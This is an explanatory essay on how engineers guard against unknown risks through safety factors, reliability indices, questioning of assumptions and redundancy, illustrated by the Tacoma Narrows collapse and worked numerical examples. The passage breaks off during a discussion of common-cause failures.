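# Safety margins and the questioning of assumptions: how engineers and organisations guard against unknown risks

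## What unknown risks are and which practices address them

Safety engineering is the practice of designing and running hazardous technology so that it rarely harms anyone. Much of it deals with dangers that engineers can identify and quantify, such as the failure of a pump with a known failure rate. It must also address *unknown risks*, which are ways a system can fail that its safety analysis omits, or misjudges because of a false assumption. Engineers and operators guard against these by building in more capacity than they expect to need and by repeatedly checking the assumptions behind a design or plan.

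The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State failed from a cause of this kind. It fell on 7 November 1940, about four months after it opened. *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*, a history by the state's transportation department (WSDOT), describes the wind that day as relatively light. The design met the requirements of accepted theory, and its designer, Leon Moisseiff, said he was "completely at a loss to explain the collapse". A federal board of engineers concluded that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces (steady pushes), including wind, that designers usually considered, according to the text reprinted in STRUCTURE magazine's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*. But the wind set the long, narrow and very flexible deck moving, and once the deck began to twist, its own motion fed the twisting until the structure broke, though experts still argue over the details.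 Designers of the 1930s had left such motion out of their calculations because they blamed earlier collapses on heavy traffic and poor workmanship. Excell's *This week in 1941 failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* recounts that nobody had realised that the forces that had wrecked shorter and lighter bridges would affect one so large.

### Risk, uncertainty and the missing term

Decision theorists use "risk" more narrowly than most people do. They say a choice is made under *risk* when the chooser knows the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and under *uncertainty* when those probabilities are unknown or too imprecise to use. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) illustrates the difference with a bet at a roulette table, which is a choice under risk, and a choice between two dinner parties, which is a choice under uncertainty. Uncertainty also includes cases in which the chooser does not know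 the possible outcomes, so decision theorists would class an "unknown risk" as uncertainty.

Hansson thinks that pure risk hardly exists outside dice, coins and roulette wheels. An engineer who treats a design decision as one under risk has chosen to simplify it. Even a well-measured failure rate leaves some doubt about whether it holds in a new setting, and some matters have no meaningful rate. For example, drivers with better brakes have driven faster or braked later, and nobody could have calculated the probability of that by studying the brakes.

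The usual tool for the countable part is probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Analysts list the scenarios that could lead to an accident, estimate the probability of each, and add them up. When the probabilities are small, the total is roughly

P(accident) ≈ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

where n is the number of scenarios on the list. A scenario that nobody listed enters this sum as zero, however likely it is in reality. The analyst cannot repair the gap by adding one more term, because estimating that term takes either a record of similar events or a chain of component failures with known rates, and both require a description of the event. Hansson makes a related point about mistakes in the analysis itself: it is hard to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is wrong.

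In *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), American nuclear regulators call this problem completeness uncertainty and distinguish the gaps in a risk assessment that analysts know about from those they don't. If analysts know that a plant has no model of earthquake damage, for instance, they can run a bounding analysis, in which they assume the worst credible outcome and show that even this adds little to the total risk. They can't do this for a gap they haven't recognised, so the guidance leaves those gaps to other methods, such as safety margins.

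Past records give some idea of how much of a system's risk tends to go unlisted. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) takes a late risk model of the Space Shuttle, which NASA analysts had used to estimate in hindsight the chance of losing the crew on each flight, and compares its results with and without the lessons of the Challenger and Columbia accidents. Just before the 25th flight, on which Challenger broke up, the chance with hindsight was about five times the chance from known risks alone. For nuclear power, the paper counts three core-melt accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one in 5,000, whereas a 1975 study had predicted one in 20,000 for American reactors. The Delta rocket, whose engineers had replaced the unreliable parts of an older model, showed almost no excess risk.

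These ratios are based on few accidents, at least for the Shuttle and for reactors. The Shuttle figure also counts only the causes that two disasters exposed, so it leaves out any that stayed hidden. The ratios are a rough guide to how much to doubt a new system's calculated risk, but not to where the next failure will start. They are not a reason to drop PRA. In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) regard PRA and safety factors as complementary. They consider PRA good for setting priorities and judging the effect of a safety measure, and safety factors necessary for dangers that have no meaningful probability.

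### What a safety factor has to compensate for

A *safety margin* is the gap designers deliberately keep between expected conditions and the point of failure. A *safety factor* is a safety margin stated as the ratio of capacity to the largest expected load, so a bridge with a factor of 2 can carry twice that load. Some margins make more sense as differences, such as the minimum distance air traffic controllers keep between aircraft.

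Hansson, following standard accounts of structural mechanics, lists five sources of failure that safety factors are supposed to cover:

1. higher loads than foreseen
2. worse material properties than foreseen
3. imperfect theory of the failure mechanism
4. possibly unknown failure mechanisms
5. human error, for example in design

Engineers can measure how loads and materials vary, but they have too little data on extreme values to replace safety factors with probability distributions. Tests on a material often cannot show whether its strength follows a gamma or a lognormal distribution (two common bell-like curves with a longer tail on one side). The two curves nearly agree around the average, where most samples fall, but can differ greatly at the extremes, where failures occur. This is one reason engineers use safety factors even for dangers they would rather treat with probabilities.

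Imperfect theory, unknown mechanisms and human error are mistakes in what engineers believe or in how they apply it. Hansson's *Safety Factors* calls them genuine uncertainty, as opposed to the "variabilities" of load and material. More measurements will narrow a variability but do little for a mistaken theory unless somebody asks whether the theory is the right one. No number of tests on steel samples, for example, would have revealed what the wind could do to the deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge.

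Whether safety factors guard against human error is disputable. *Enhancement of structural safety by safety factors* cites research that attributes the large majority of structural failures to human error, and argues that safety factors by their nature do not cover it. That seems too strong as a general claim. If a mistake in the drawings leaves a beam 30% weaker than intended, a safety factor of 2 still leaves it with 1.4 times the strength it needs. But if the mistake leaves the beam with a third of its intended strength, the factor falls to about 0.67 and the beam fails under its expected load. How much protection safety factors give therefore depends on how large the errors behind real collapses are. To the extent that they are gross errors, having a second engineer check the design does more to prevent collapse than adding steel.

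### Four groups of safety practice

In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) collected 24 principles from the safety engineering literature and sorted them into four groups: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. For unknown risks, it is useful to compare the groups by how much their users must know in advance about the cause of a failure.

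**Inherently safe design** removes or reduces a hazard instead of containing it. Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, gives the example of a string trimmer, which cuts grass without the sharp, fast-spinning blade of a rotary mower. The designer has to know that the blade is dangerous but does not have to foresee how somebody's foot might reach it. However, the replacement can bring hazards of its own. In the 1930s chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) replaced refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which were variously toxic, flammable or corrosive. CFCs avoided those dangers, but scientists later discovered that they could harm the environment. Engineers can also reduce a hazard by using less of a dangerous substance, and have designed home refrigerators that need as little as 120 grams of flammable isobutane.

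**Safety reserves** are capacity beyond the expected need, and safety factors are the main way of setting them. Trees have them too, and the extra strength of a stem lets a tree survive a storm even after insect damage. A reserve can therefore protect against an unforeseen cause, but only if that cause draws on the same capacity that the designer enlarged. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge had adequate strength against static loads but very little stiffness against twisting. An earlier design by Clark Eldridge had a stiffening truss 25 feet deep, where Moisseiff's had 8-foot girders. WSDOT reports that leading engineers who have studied Eldridge's version believe it would still be standing. Designers of the time valued such trusses mainly for controlling movement from traffic and temperature, so this one would have been a reserve against a danger they had not identified. It would also have made the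 bridge heavier. Reserves always have drawbacks, and a tree with a thick stem can lose the competition for light to a taller, thinner neighbour.

In **safe fail**, designers assume that something will break and arrange for the result to be harmless. In a *fail-safe* device, a fault, or doubt about a fault, leads to a harmless state such as stopping. A familiar example is the dead man's handle, which stops a train when the driver lets go, whether the driver has fallen asleep or had a heart attack. The designer still has to choose the right symptom for the device to respond to. A safety valve on a boiler opens at high pressure whatever the cause, but it gives no protection against a crack that opens at normal pressure. Safeguards that work just by being present avoid this difficulty. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare contrast these passive safeguards, which rely on physical principles,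 with active ones, which depend on less reliable mechanisms to detect the problem and recover from it.

Two ideas related to safe fail are *redundancy*, which means having more than one component or safeguard able to do the same job, and *defence in depth*, which means having successive safeguards of different kinds so that no single failure leads to harm. Sweden, for example, plans to put its nuclear waste in copper canisters surrounded by clay, deep in rock chosen to slow any leak. Hansson notes that the whole series would be unnecessary by the usual standards of PRA. But the copper may fail in a way that nobody included in the calculations, and the clay would then still be there. By contrast, the builders of the Titanic divided its hull into sixteen watertight compartments, four of which could flood without danger, and provided lifeboats for only about half of those on board because people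 believed the ship was unsinkable. Extra layers may protect much less than their number suggests if one cause can defeat several at once (a *common-cause failure*).

**Procedural safeguards** are things people do, such as training, inspecting equipment, using checklists, reporting problems, or wearing steel-toed shoes to mow the lawn. Hendershot ranks procedures as usually, though not always, the least reliable kind of protection, since people have to remember them and bother to follow them. Many also presuppose a known cause, as when an inspector looks for rust. Hansson, in *Safety Engineering*, recommends two that don't: authorising workers to stop a process they consider acutely dangerous, and running anonymous systems for reporting mistakes. Workers can use either when they suspect a problem but can't yet explain it. Questioning assumptions is also a procedural safeguard, and it can reveal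 that the analysis itself was wrong, which no physical safeguard can do.

### Why reserves and questioning need each other

A reserve gives engineers time to respond when an assumption is wrong. The deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge moved visibly from the start. STRUCTURE magazine (2018) cites a recorded observation of oscillations with an amplitude of 48 inches in winds of only 3 to 4 miles an hour. The bridge was strong enough to survive this for months while engineers studied remedies. According to Bridge Masters' *Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, a company's account of the collapse, officials planned to reshape the deck so that wind would flow past it more easily, but the bridge fell before the work was done. The reserve did about as much as a reserve can by keeping the bridge up while the evidence came in, but the response was too slow.

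The time that a safety margin provides is wasted unless engineers use it to question their assumptions. Hendershot advises designers to re-examine their original assumptions about a hazard after an *accident precursor*, an event that warns of a more serious accident. For the launch vehicles that Benjamin and colleagues studied, the total chance of loss typically halved after about 40 flights, because engineers removed each unexpected cause once it had appeared. Several of those causes were discovered when a vehicle was lost. With a larger margin, some such causes would instead show up as damage that engineers can inspect.

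Questioning assumptions before construction can also reveal errors that no affordable safety margin would cover. Four months after the Tacoma collapse, J. K. Finch, a professor of civil engineering at Columbia University, published a review of more than a century of suspension bridge failures. Wind had destroyed light, flexible spans before, but engineers had forgotten. A reviewer in 1938 who asked why those bridges fell could not have explained the twisting, because engineers then understood little about aerodynamic forces. But the reviewer could still have asked for a wind tunnel test of a model, which the United States now requires for every bridge built with federal money. Reviewers find only the problems they think to ask about, so a structure still needs a safety margin for the others.

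A team guarding against unknown risks first decides how large a safety factor it needs, then adds backups that will not all fail together. Next it writes down its remaining assumptions, with the signs that would show each one is false, and holds sessions in which people look for ways to make the plan fail. Once the system is running, the team has to stop others from gradually using up the margin, and the organisation has to make sure that doubts among frontline workers reach someone with the power to act on them. Companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems of the day, similarly have to set margins on what a model can do, layer safeguards around it, and test their beliefs about both.

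## Choosing and sizing a safety factor

Every safety factor applies to one way of failing, so an engineer has to identify the failure before choosing the factor. A steel beam can snap, bend permanently, buckle sideways or crack after many small loads, and the relevant load and the beam's capacity differ for each. The engineer estimates the largest load expected in service and the load at which the part would fail in that way, then chooses the minimum ratio of the second to the first. Someone then tests whether the finished part meets that ratio.

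American aircraft rules follow these steps closely. The Code of Federal Regulations' rules for large helicopters define the *limit load* as the largest load expected in service and the *ultimate load* as the limit load times a safety factor. For airliners, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Factor of safety*, last amended in 1970 and still in force in February 2026, sets the factor at 1.5. Manufacturers must check their estimates of load as well as strength. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires them to confirm their methods of calculating loads by measurements in flight, unless they can show that the methods are reliable.

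The strength requirement covers two kinds of failure. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Factor of safety* (2008), the version then in force for small aeroplanes, required a structure to carry limit loads without harmful permanent deformation, and ultimate loads for at least three seconds without failing. A wing with a limit load of 10 tonnes and an ultimate load of 15 therefore had to carry 10 tonnes without staying harmfully bent, but it could stay harmfully bent after carrying 15, provided it held for at least three seconds.

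The arithmetic is simple. If C is the capacity and L the expected load, then

safety factor = C ÷ L

safety margin = C ÷ L − 1

A wing that breaks at 18 tonnes when the limit load is 10 has a safety factor of 1.8 and a margin of 0.8. Aerospace engineers often calculate the margin after applying the required factor, which for the same wing, with a required factor of 1.5, gives 18 ÷ 15 − 1 = 0.2. Readers of a design report have to find out which convention it uses, because a margin of zero means that the part breaks at its expected load under the first convention and that it exactly meets the requirement under the second.

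### The reliability index

Load and capacity both vary. Two beams from the same mill differ in strength, and the heaviest snowfall differs from one winter to the next. A ratio of two single figures leaves this out, so engineers who have enough data calculate a *reliability index*, β:

β = (μ_C − μ_L) ÷ √(σ_C² + σ_L²)

Here μ is a mean and σ a standard deviation, which measures how widely values spread around the mean. A part fails when its capacity is smaller than its load, so that C − L is negative. If capacity and load are independent and each follows a normal distribution (the symmetrical bell curve), their difference does too. Its mean is μ_C − μ_L, and its variance, the square of its standard deviation, is the sum of the two variances. So β is the number of standard deviations between the mean difference and the point of failure. The probability of failure is Φ(−β), where Φ is the cumulative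 normal distribution. For rough work, Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, approximates this probability as 10^(−β), which is adequate for β between 1 and 4.

Suppose a column has an average capacity of 200 tonnes and an average load of 100 tonnes, with a standard deviation of 20 tonnes for each. Its safety factor is 2, its reliability index is 100 ÷ 28.3 = 3.54, and its probability of failure is about 0.0002, or one column in 5,000. If the standard deviation is instead 40 tonnes for the capacity and 30 tonnes for the load, the safety factor is still 2, but the reliability index drops to 100 ÷ 50 = 2 and the probability of failure rises to about 2.3%, more than a hundred times as high.

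The probability of failure also depends on the shape of the load and capacity distributions. If both are lognormal for the first column, with the same means and standard deviations as before, its probability of failure is about 0.0007 instead of 0.0002. Ordinary tests on samples often can't show which shape is right, so an engineer should treat 0.0002 as a rough estimate.

Engineers can also use the formula in reverse, to find the capacity they need for a target β. Vrouwenvelder reports that Eurocode, the European standard for structural design, has a standard target of 3.8 over a 50-year working life. The target rises to 4.3 if the consequences of failure would be grave and falls to 3.3 if they would be minor. On the normal curve, these targets correspond to failure probabilities of about 0.00007, 0.000009 and 0.0005. To reach 3.8, the first column would need a mean capacity of 100 + 3.8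 × 28.3 = 207.5 tonnes, a safety factor of slightly under 2.1. Vrouwenvelder objects that the Eurocode targets ignore the cost of extra safety, although in theory engineers should aim higher where strength is cheap.

### Partial factors

Engineers who work to modern codes seldom rely on one overall factor. They use *partial factors*, which raise each load and lower each capacity separately, so that a fairly predictable load, such as a building's own weight, can have a smaller factor than the wind. For one load and one capacity, the rule that Clausen and Cantwell give in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* amounts to

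γ_L × L_k ≤ C_k ÷ γ_C

where the two γs are partial factors of at least 1. L_k and C_k are *characteristic values*, single figures that stand in for a whole distribution. For capacity, engineers usually take the value that 95% of specimens exceed. For a load they take the mean or a high value that the load seldom exceeds. This approach is called limit-state design, because each check concerns one *limit state*, the boundary between an acceptable condition and a failed one.

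Code committees can derive partial factors from a target β. In a relatively simple method that Vrouwenvelder describes, each variable gets a design value

x_d = μ × (1 − α × β × V)

where V is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and α, which lies between −1 and 1, reflects how much that variable contributes to the total uncertainty. The partial factor is then the ratio between the design value and the characteristic value, with the larger figure on top.

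For the first column, load and capacity contribute equally, so α is 0.71 for the capacity and −0.71 for the load. With a target β of 3.8, the design capacity is 146 tonnes and the design load is 154 tonnes. The characteristic capacity is 200 − 1.64 × 20 = 167 tonnes, so γ_C is 167 ÷ 146, or 1.14. If the characteristic load is the mean, γ_L is 154 ÷ 100, or 1.54. The column narrowly fails the check, as it should, because its own β of 3.54 is below the target.

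A committee can't derive new factors for every column in Europe, so it averages α over a representative set of structural elements and publishes one set of factors for all of them. Designs therefore reach the target reliability only on average, as Teichgräber (2024) points out in *On the edge of structural code development*. Engineers also usually check individual elements without analysing the structure as a whole.

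Engineers can apply a safety factor at the wrong point in a calculation. In Eurocode, the factor for a load is the product of two others, one for uncertainty about the load and one for uncertainty about how the structure responds. Teichgräber shows that when the response is not proportional to the load, applying a factor before the calculation leads to a different design than applying it afterwards. Wind pressure, for instance, rises with the square of wind speed, so a factor of 1.5 on the speed makes the pressure 2.25 times as high, rather than 1.5 times. Some loads, such as wind and snow, rarely peak together, so engineers also multiply the accompanying load by a combination factor, typically below 1.

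A code that has worked well for years can become less reliable when engineers adopt better models. Teichgräber uses the term "hidden safety" for reserves built into a standard model, such as a load formula that tends to overestimate. Replacing such a formula with a more accurate one reduces the uncertainty but may also remove the hidden reserve. The published partial factors may then no longer give the reliability expected of them.

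### Where the numbers came from

Nineteenth-century engineers adopted overall safety factors without an agreed way to choose them. According to Teichgräber, different authors and codes recommended different values, which engineers adjusted over time until they reached a level of safety that society accepted. In Britain the factor for reinforcing steel was 2.0 in the early twentieth century. In 1939 the British Standards Institution lowered it to 1.8 for parts in direct tension and 1.6 for parts that bend, to save steel for the war. Engineers found the lower factors acceptable and settled on 1.7 for both after the war.

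That history is weaker evidence than it looks. If the lower factors had raised the yearly chance of collapse from one in a million to one in 100,000, a few years of experience would hardly have shown it. The experience did rule out a disastrous choice. The record for common structures like reinforced concrete beams has since grown very long, but a designer of something new has no such record.

Weight limits the safety factor in aircraft. An airliner with a factor of 5 would probably be too heavy to take off, so its designers use 1.5 and compensate by measuring loads, inspecting materials and maintaining parts strictly. They use a higher factor where they are less certain. *Special factors of safety*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires applicants to set a special factor for any part whose critical design value is uncertain, which is likely to deteriorate before its normal replacement,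 or which varies appreciably because of how it is made or inspected. Pressurised cabins also need a higher factor. The Code's rules for small aeroplanes include a load case at 1.33 times the maximum relief pressure, and the usual factor of 1.5 brings the total to about 2. Weight matters even more in spacecraft, so their designers use factors as low as 1.2 for some parts.

Engineers commonly give passenger lift ropes safety factors of around ten, because the ropes wear as they bend over pulleys, people's lives depend on them, and thicker rope adds little to the cost of a building.

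Toxicologists use safety factors to estimate a safe dose for people from tests on animals. They start with the highest dose at which the animals showed no adverse effect and divide it by 10, in case people are more sensitive than the animals. They commonly divide by 10 again because some people, such as pregnant women, may be more sensitive than others. If rats showed no harm at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the reference dose for people would be 0.5. Clausen and Cantwell list three further divisors: one for tests that were too short (usually below 10), one for gaps in the data (from 1 to 100) and one for expert judgement (normally below 10).

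Toxicologists multiply their safety factors together, as though the worst case could occur for every factor at once. The product of many cautious factors can be very large, and it is hard to say how much protection it gives because nobody has measured the human response it is meant to predict. When several special factors apply to an aircraft part, engineers use only the highest.

New data can justify either a smaller or a larger safety factor. Toxicologists often reduce the factor as knowledge grows, but Clausen and Cantwell note that new data could also show people to be much more sensitive to a substance than rats are, in which case the right divisor would be larger than 10. Designers who count on research to shrink the factor are therefore assuming its results in advance.

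Clausen and Cantwell compare safety factors with the rule that drivers should stay three seconds behind the car in front. Two seconds may be too few for people with slow reactions, and four would add travel time for safety that three already provides. The rule reflects a good deal of knowledge about brakes and drivers, but nobody derived it by weighing the probability of each outcome against its value. It is easy to follow and good enough, and much the same is true of engineering safety factors.

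### Errors that the index leaves out

The reliability index deals with variation in loads and materials, which make up only two of the five sources of failure that safety factors are meant to cover. The column's probability of 0.0002 assumes that nobody made a mistake. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance of an unnoticed error that cuts its mean capacity by 40%, from 200 tonnes to 120. With the error, β is 20 ÷ 28.3 = 0.71 and the column has a 24% chance of failing. Its overall probability of failure is

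0.99 × 0.0002 + 0.01 × 0.24 = 0.0026

or about 13 times the original figure, and over nine-tenths of it comes from the error. With a safety factor of 3, the column has a mean capacity of 300 tonnes, or 180 after the error, and its overall probability of failure falls to about 0.00002. That assumes that the stronger column's capacity still has a standard deviation of 20 tonnes. If the deviation grows with the column, to 30 tonnes, the result is about 0.00013, which is still a twentieth of the figure for a factor of 2.

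Extra strength helps much less against a larger error. The table adds a mistake that removes two-thirds of the capacity, and the alternative of paying a second engineer who catches nine out of ten errors. The mean load is 100 tonnes and both standard deviations are 20 tonnes.

| Design | No errors | 1% chance of losing 40% of capacity | 1% chance of losing two-thirds of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
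| Factor of 2 | 0.0002 | 0.0026 | 0.009 |
| Factor of 3 | below one in a trillion | 0.00002 | 0.005 |
| Factor of 2 with a second engineer | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | 0.001 |

The larger safety factor protects against the moderate error far better than the second engineer does. Checking is the better choice against the gross error, because even the stronger column fails half the time when that error is present.

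Investigations of real failures suggest that gross errors are the main cause. *Causes of structural failures with steel structures* (2017) covers more than 400 collapses, incidents and cases of serious damage over four centuries. The cause was most often a gross human error, and rarely the combination of ordinary variations that reliability analysis considers. Construction errors were more common than design errors. *Influence of human error on structural reliability* likewise attributes only a minority of failures to unexpectedly high loads or weak materials. *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety* (Ren, Terwel and van Gelder, 2023) reviews 216 publications and reports that many studies attribute 60% to 90% of structural failures to human error.

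These percentages describe the failures that still occur after safety factors have prevented most of those from ordinary variation, so a high share for human error is partly a sign that the factors work. Investigators also differ in what they count as an error. Ren and colleagues complain that many investigators stop once they have found a mistake and never ask what led a competent person to make it, such as a bad schedule or too small a budget for checking. Investigators who look for someone to blame will usually find someone, which raises the share attributed to human error.

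Even so, the evidence is enough to show that a computed failure probability leaves out much of the real risk. Ren and colleagues confirm that partial factors do not include uncertainty from human error, and they quote the engineer Allen's view that safety factors are "essentially ineffective against most failures due to human error". The table suggests he is right about gross errors but too pessimistic about moderate ones.

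Ordinary mistakes can use up a safety factor. In a Swedish exercise, 16 structural engineers each did the same fairly well-defined task, which included calculating the loads in a five-storey concrete building. *Uncertainty caused variability in preliminary structural design of buildings* reports that for one column the highest calculated load was three times the lowest, before anyone had chosen a safety factor. If the true load was between these, at √3 (about 1.7) times the lowest answer, an engineer who relied on that answer and applied a factor of 2 would have had a real factor of only about 1.15. This was preliminary design, and later checks would probably have caught some of the differences.

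Some researchers have tried to make the calculation account for errors. Ren and colleagues cite Nowak, who proposed four ways to do this: change the distribution of an existing variable, add a new variable, alter the equation that defines failure, or add an equation for another kind of failure. The column example uses the first, which works for a weak batch of concrete or a misplaced decimal point. Adding an equation for another kind of failure requires somebody to have thought of that failure.

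### Whether probabilities should replace safety factors

Engineers have argued for decades that they should drop safety factors and design for a stated probability of failure instead. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design*, an early statement of the case, treats the safety factor as a variable with its own distribution, since both load and capacity vary. On this view, a single value of the factor is significant only as an indication of where that distribution lies, and the probability of failure is the only rational measure of safety. The two columns with a factor of 2 support this, because a code that requires the same factor for both allows one to carry a hundred times the risk of the other.

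Probabilities also allow designers to compare safety with cost. In the basic method Vrouwenvelder describes, they look for the design with the lowest total of building cost plus the probability of failure times the cost of failure. Suppose the collapse of the more variable column would cost €10 million. Cutting its probability of failure from 2.3% to 0.02% is then worth about €225,000, which the owner can compare with the price of better steel or the benefit of spending the money on another part of the building. More even reliability would also help the environment by letting engineers use less material without making structures less safe overall. The building sector in the European Union uses 1,200 to 1,400 million tonnes of material a year by Teichgräber's count.

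Traditional factors can also serve commercial interests. *Enhancement of structural safety by safety factors* notes that small changes in a factor can shift market share between construction methods, and that people have sometimes used factors to keep certain materials out of the market. A probability with published assumptions would be easier to challenge than a factor set by custom, although someone with an interest in the outcome could also choose the assumptions.

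Doorn and Hansson, who want to keep both methods, object that in most applications engineers know too little for a probabilistic assessment to give an objective value for either the probability of failure or the damage. Probabilists answer that a probability need not be objective to be useful in a decision. Vrouwenvelder concedes that structural engineers lack the data to treat their probabilities as observed frequencies. They generally treat them as Bayesian degrees of belief, which express how confident a well-informed person should be and can change with new evidence.

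This answer succeeds only if the degree of belief includes everything the engineer has reason to doubt, and the engineer has reason to doubt the analysis itself. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out what follows from that. Let X be the accident and A the proposition that the argument behind the risk estimate is sound. An analysis gives only P(X | A), the probability of the accident if the argument is sound. The probability that matters for a decision is

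P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report is seriously flawed and, if it is, one chance in a thousand of the catastrophe. Multiplying these gives one in a million, so the reader should consider the catastrophe about a thousand times more likely than the report claims.

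The same calculation applies when the chance of an error is added to the column example. With a safety factor of 3 and no errors, the computed probability of failure is below one in a trillion, but a 1% chance of a moderate mistake raises it about 30 million times. For the column with the wide deviations, the same chance of error raises the probability only from 2.3% to 2.6%. Ord and colleagues stress that the chance of a flaw outweighs the computed risk when that risk is tiny, and that it deserves attention when the stakes are very high.

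The formula requires an estimate of how often analyses are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a model of biomedical publishing which estimates that journals would retract between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained mistakes, mostly from rounding and copying. These figures come from other fields, and many of the mistakes would have been harmless in a risk assessment. Even so, the figures make it hard to believe that any single analysis has less than one chance in a million of being wrong.

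Ord and colleagues make the estimate more manageable by dividing the soundness of an argument into an adequate theory, an adequate model based on it, and correct calculations. If a reviewer is 99% confident of each, the chance that all three hold is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97%. The division also helps the reviewer decide what to check. Repeating the arithmetic would have caught the mismatch between imperial and metric units that destroyed a Mars probe in 1999, but it would not reveal that a model omits a force.

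One objection is that a flawed analysis might have overstated the risk. Ord and colleagues reply that a computed probability close to zero can hardly go any lower, so nearly any correction raises it. Another objection is that the argument is no use, because every new analysis might be flawed too. They reply that a second argument, independent of the first, reduces the chance that both are wrong. If each has one chance in 100 of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. Analyses by two teams that use the same textbook and the same wind data are not independent in this sense.

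A harder problem is that P(X | not A) is usually a guess. Nobody knows how likely an accident is if the analysis is wrong in some unspecified way, and changing the guess from one in 1,000 to one in 10 raises the answer a hundredfold. The formula therefore shows that a very small figure is unreliable but doesn't supply a better one. Such a figure came up in the debate over the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some critics feared might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10 to the power of −40. If the reasoning has even one chance in a billion of being flawed, it makes no practical difference whether the computed figure is 10 to the power of −40 or 10 to the power of −20.

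In practice the two methods have partly merged. *Safety Factors and Probability in Structural Design* (1969) proposed combining an allowable risk with an uncertainty factor that leaves room for judgement and incomplete knowledge. Elishakoff (2004), in *Safety Factors and Reliability*, argues that safety factors make more sense when engineers see them in probabilistic terms. Partial factors derived from a target β are a compromise of this kind. The probabilists are right that engineers should use distributions to size a factor where they have good data, and to compare designs. Ord and colleagues' argument is a reason not to go further and trim the factor until the computed probability only just meets a very low target, because the strength removed might have kept a flawed design standing.

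### When the factor is for the wrong failure

Engineers can apply a safety factor only to a type of failure they have identified. According to Teichgräber, the stone in an ancient Greek temple carried perhaps a tenth or a hundredth of the load that would crush it. Temples could still fall because their stability depended on their shape, and even a safety factor of 100 against crushing gives no protection against toppling.

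The Tacoma Narrows Bridge was a modern example of the same weakness. It was strong enough for steady loads but not stiff enough to resist twisting. Steel twice as strong would have raised the safety factor against static wind, but stronger steel is hardly any stiffer, so a deck of the same dimensions would have twisted in much the same way.

A calculated probability would have been no better. An analyst in 1938 could have calculated β for the deck under static wind and got an excellent result, because the failure equation had no term for twisting. In the terms Ord and colleagues use, the model was flawed even though the arithmetic was correct.

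Designers can reduce this danger by listing every failure mode they know of, along with its safety factor and the test that supports that factor. A bridge designer who made such a list in 1938 would have had a figure for static wind load and a blank for wind-driven motion, if anyone had thought to list motion.

Structural engineers have developed the idea of *robustness* to deal with failures that nobody has listed. Vrouwenvelder considers completely unknown hazards very rare and worries more about those that people have forgotten, neglected or underestimated. To test for robustness, the engineer assumes some local damage, whatever its cause, and checks that it does not spread into total collapse. A designer might take one column out of the calculations for a building and see whether the beams above can pass its load to the neighbouring columns. The result applies whether a lorry, a gas explosion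 or a mistake in the drawings removed the column, as long as the same event leaves the neighbouring columns standing.

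## Adding backups that do not fail together

A building can stay up after losing a column if the neighbouring columns can carry the load. Engineers provide the same protection when they install a second pump, a third hydraulic system or a fourth engine. Redundancy suits unknown risks because the designer does not need to know why one unit might fail, as long as another still works when it does. Engineers must decide how many backups to install, whether to make them identical, whether to keep them all running, and how far to separate them.

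### How many units

Suppose a cooling pump has a probability p of failing during some period, and one working pump is enough. If the failures are independent, meaning that the failure of one pump does not change the chance that another fails, the chance of losing two pumps is p × p. For n pumps,

P(all fail) = pⁿ

With a p of 0.001, two pumps fail together one time in a million and three pumps one time in a billion.

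This multiplication lets manufacturers claim a reliability they could never measure. American regulators want the safety-critical elements of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours of use, and no laboratory can run a test for that long. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, explains that engineers instead establish a modest failure rate for each unit and multiply these rates together.

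A faulty computer or sensor may give a wrong answer instead of none, so its backups also have to expose the error. If two units disagree, something is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which one to believe. Detecting the disagreement is enough if the system can safely stop. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports that Swedish State Railways ran two separately written programs around Gothenburg and turned the signals red whenever the programs disagreed. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its designers often use three units and accept the majority answer. (The Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors for the angle of the oncoming air, but the software involved in its two crashes used only one at a time.) If each of the three units fails independently with probability p, the probability that at least two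 fail and defeat the majority vote is about 3p², or 0.000003 when p is 0.001.

False alarms also affect how many backups are needed. If either of two detectors can shut down a plant, operators miss a real danger only when both detectors fail, but they lose production whenever either gives a false alarm. Requiring two of three detectors to agree prevents most needless shutdowns but slightly raises the chance of missing a real danger.

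### When one cause hits every unit

The formula pⁿ is wrong if some causes disable all the units at once. In the simplest common-cause model, a share c of each unit's failures comes from such causes and the rest are independent. (Reliability engineers usually write β for this share, but β is also the symbol for the reliability index.) The chance of losing every unit is then approximately

P(all fail) ≈ c × p + ((1 − c) × p)ⁿ

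If two units each have a 0.001 probability of failing, and a tenth of that probability comes from causes that disable both, the probability that a shared cause disables both is 0.0001. The probability that both fail independently is 0.0009², or about 0.0000008. The total probability of joint failure is therefore about 0.0001, a hundred times the 0.000001 expected if all failures were independent.

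| Units | Independent | c = 0.01 | c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
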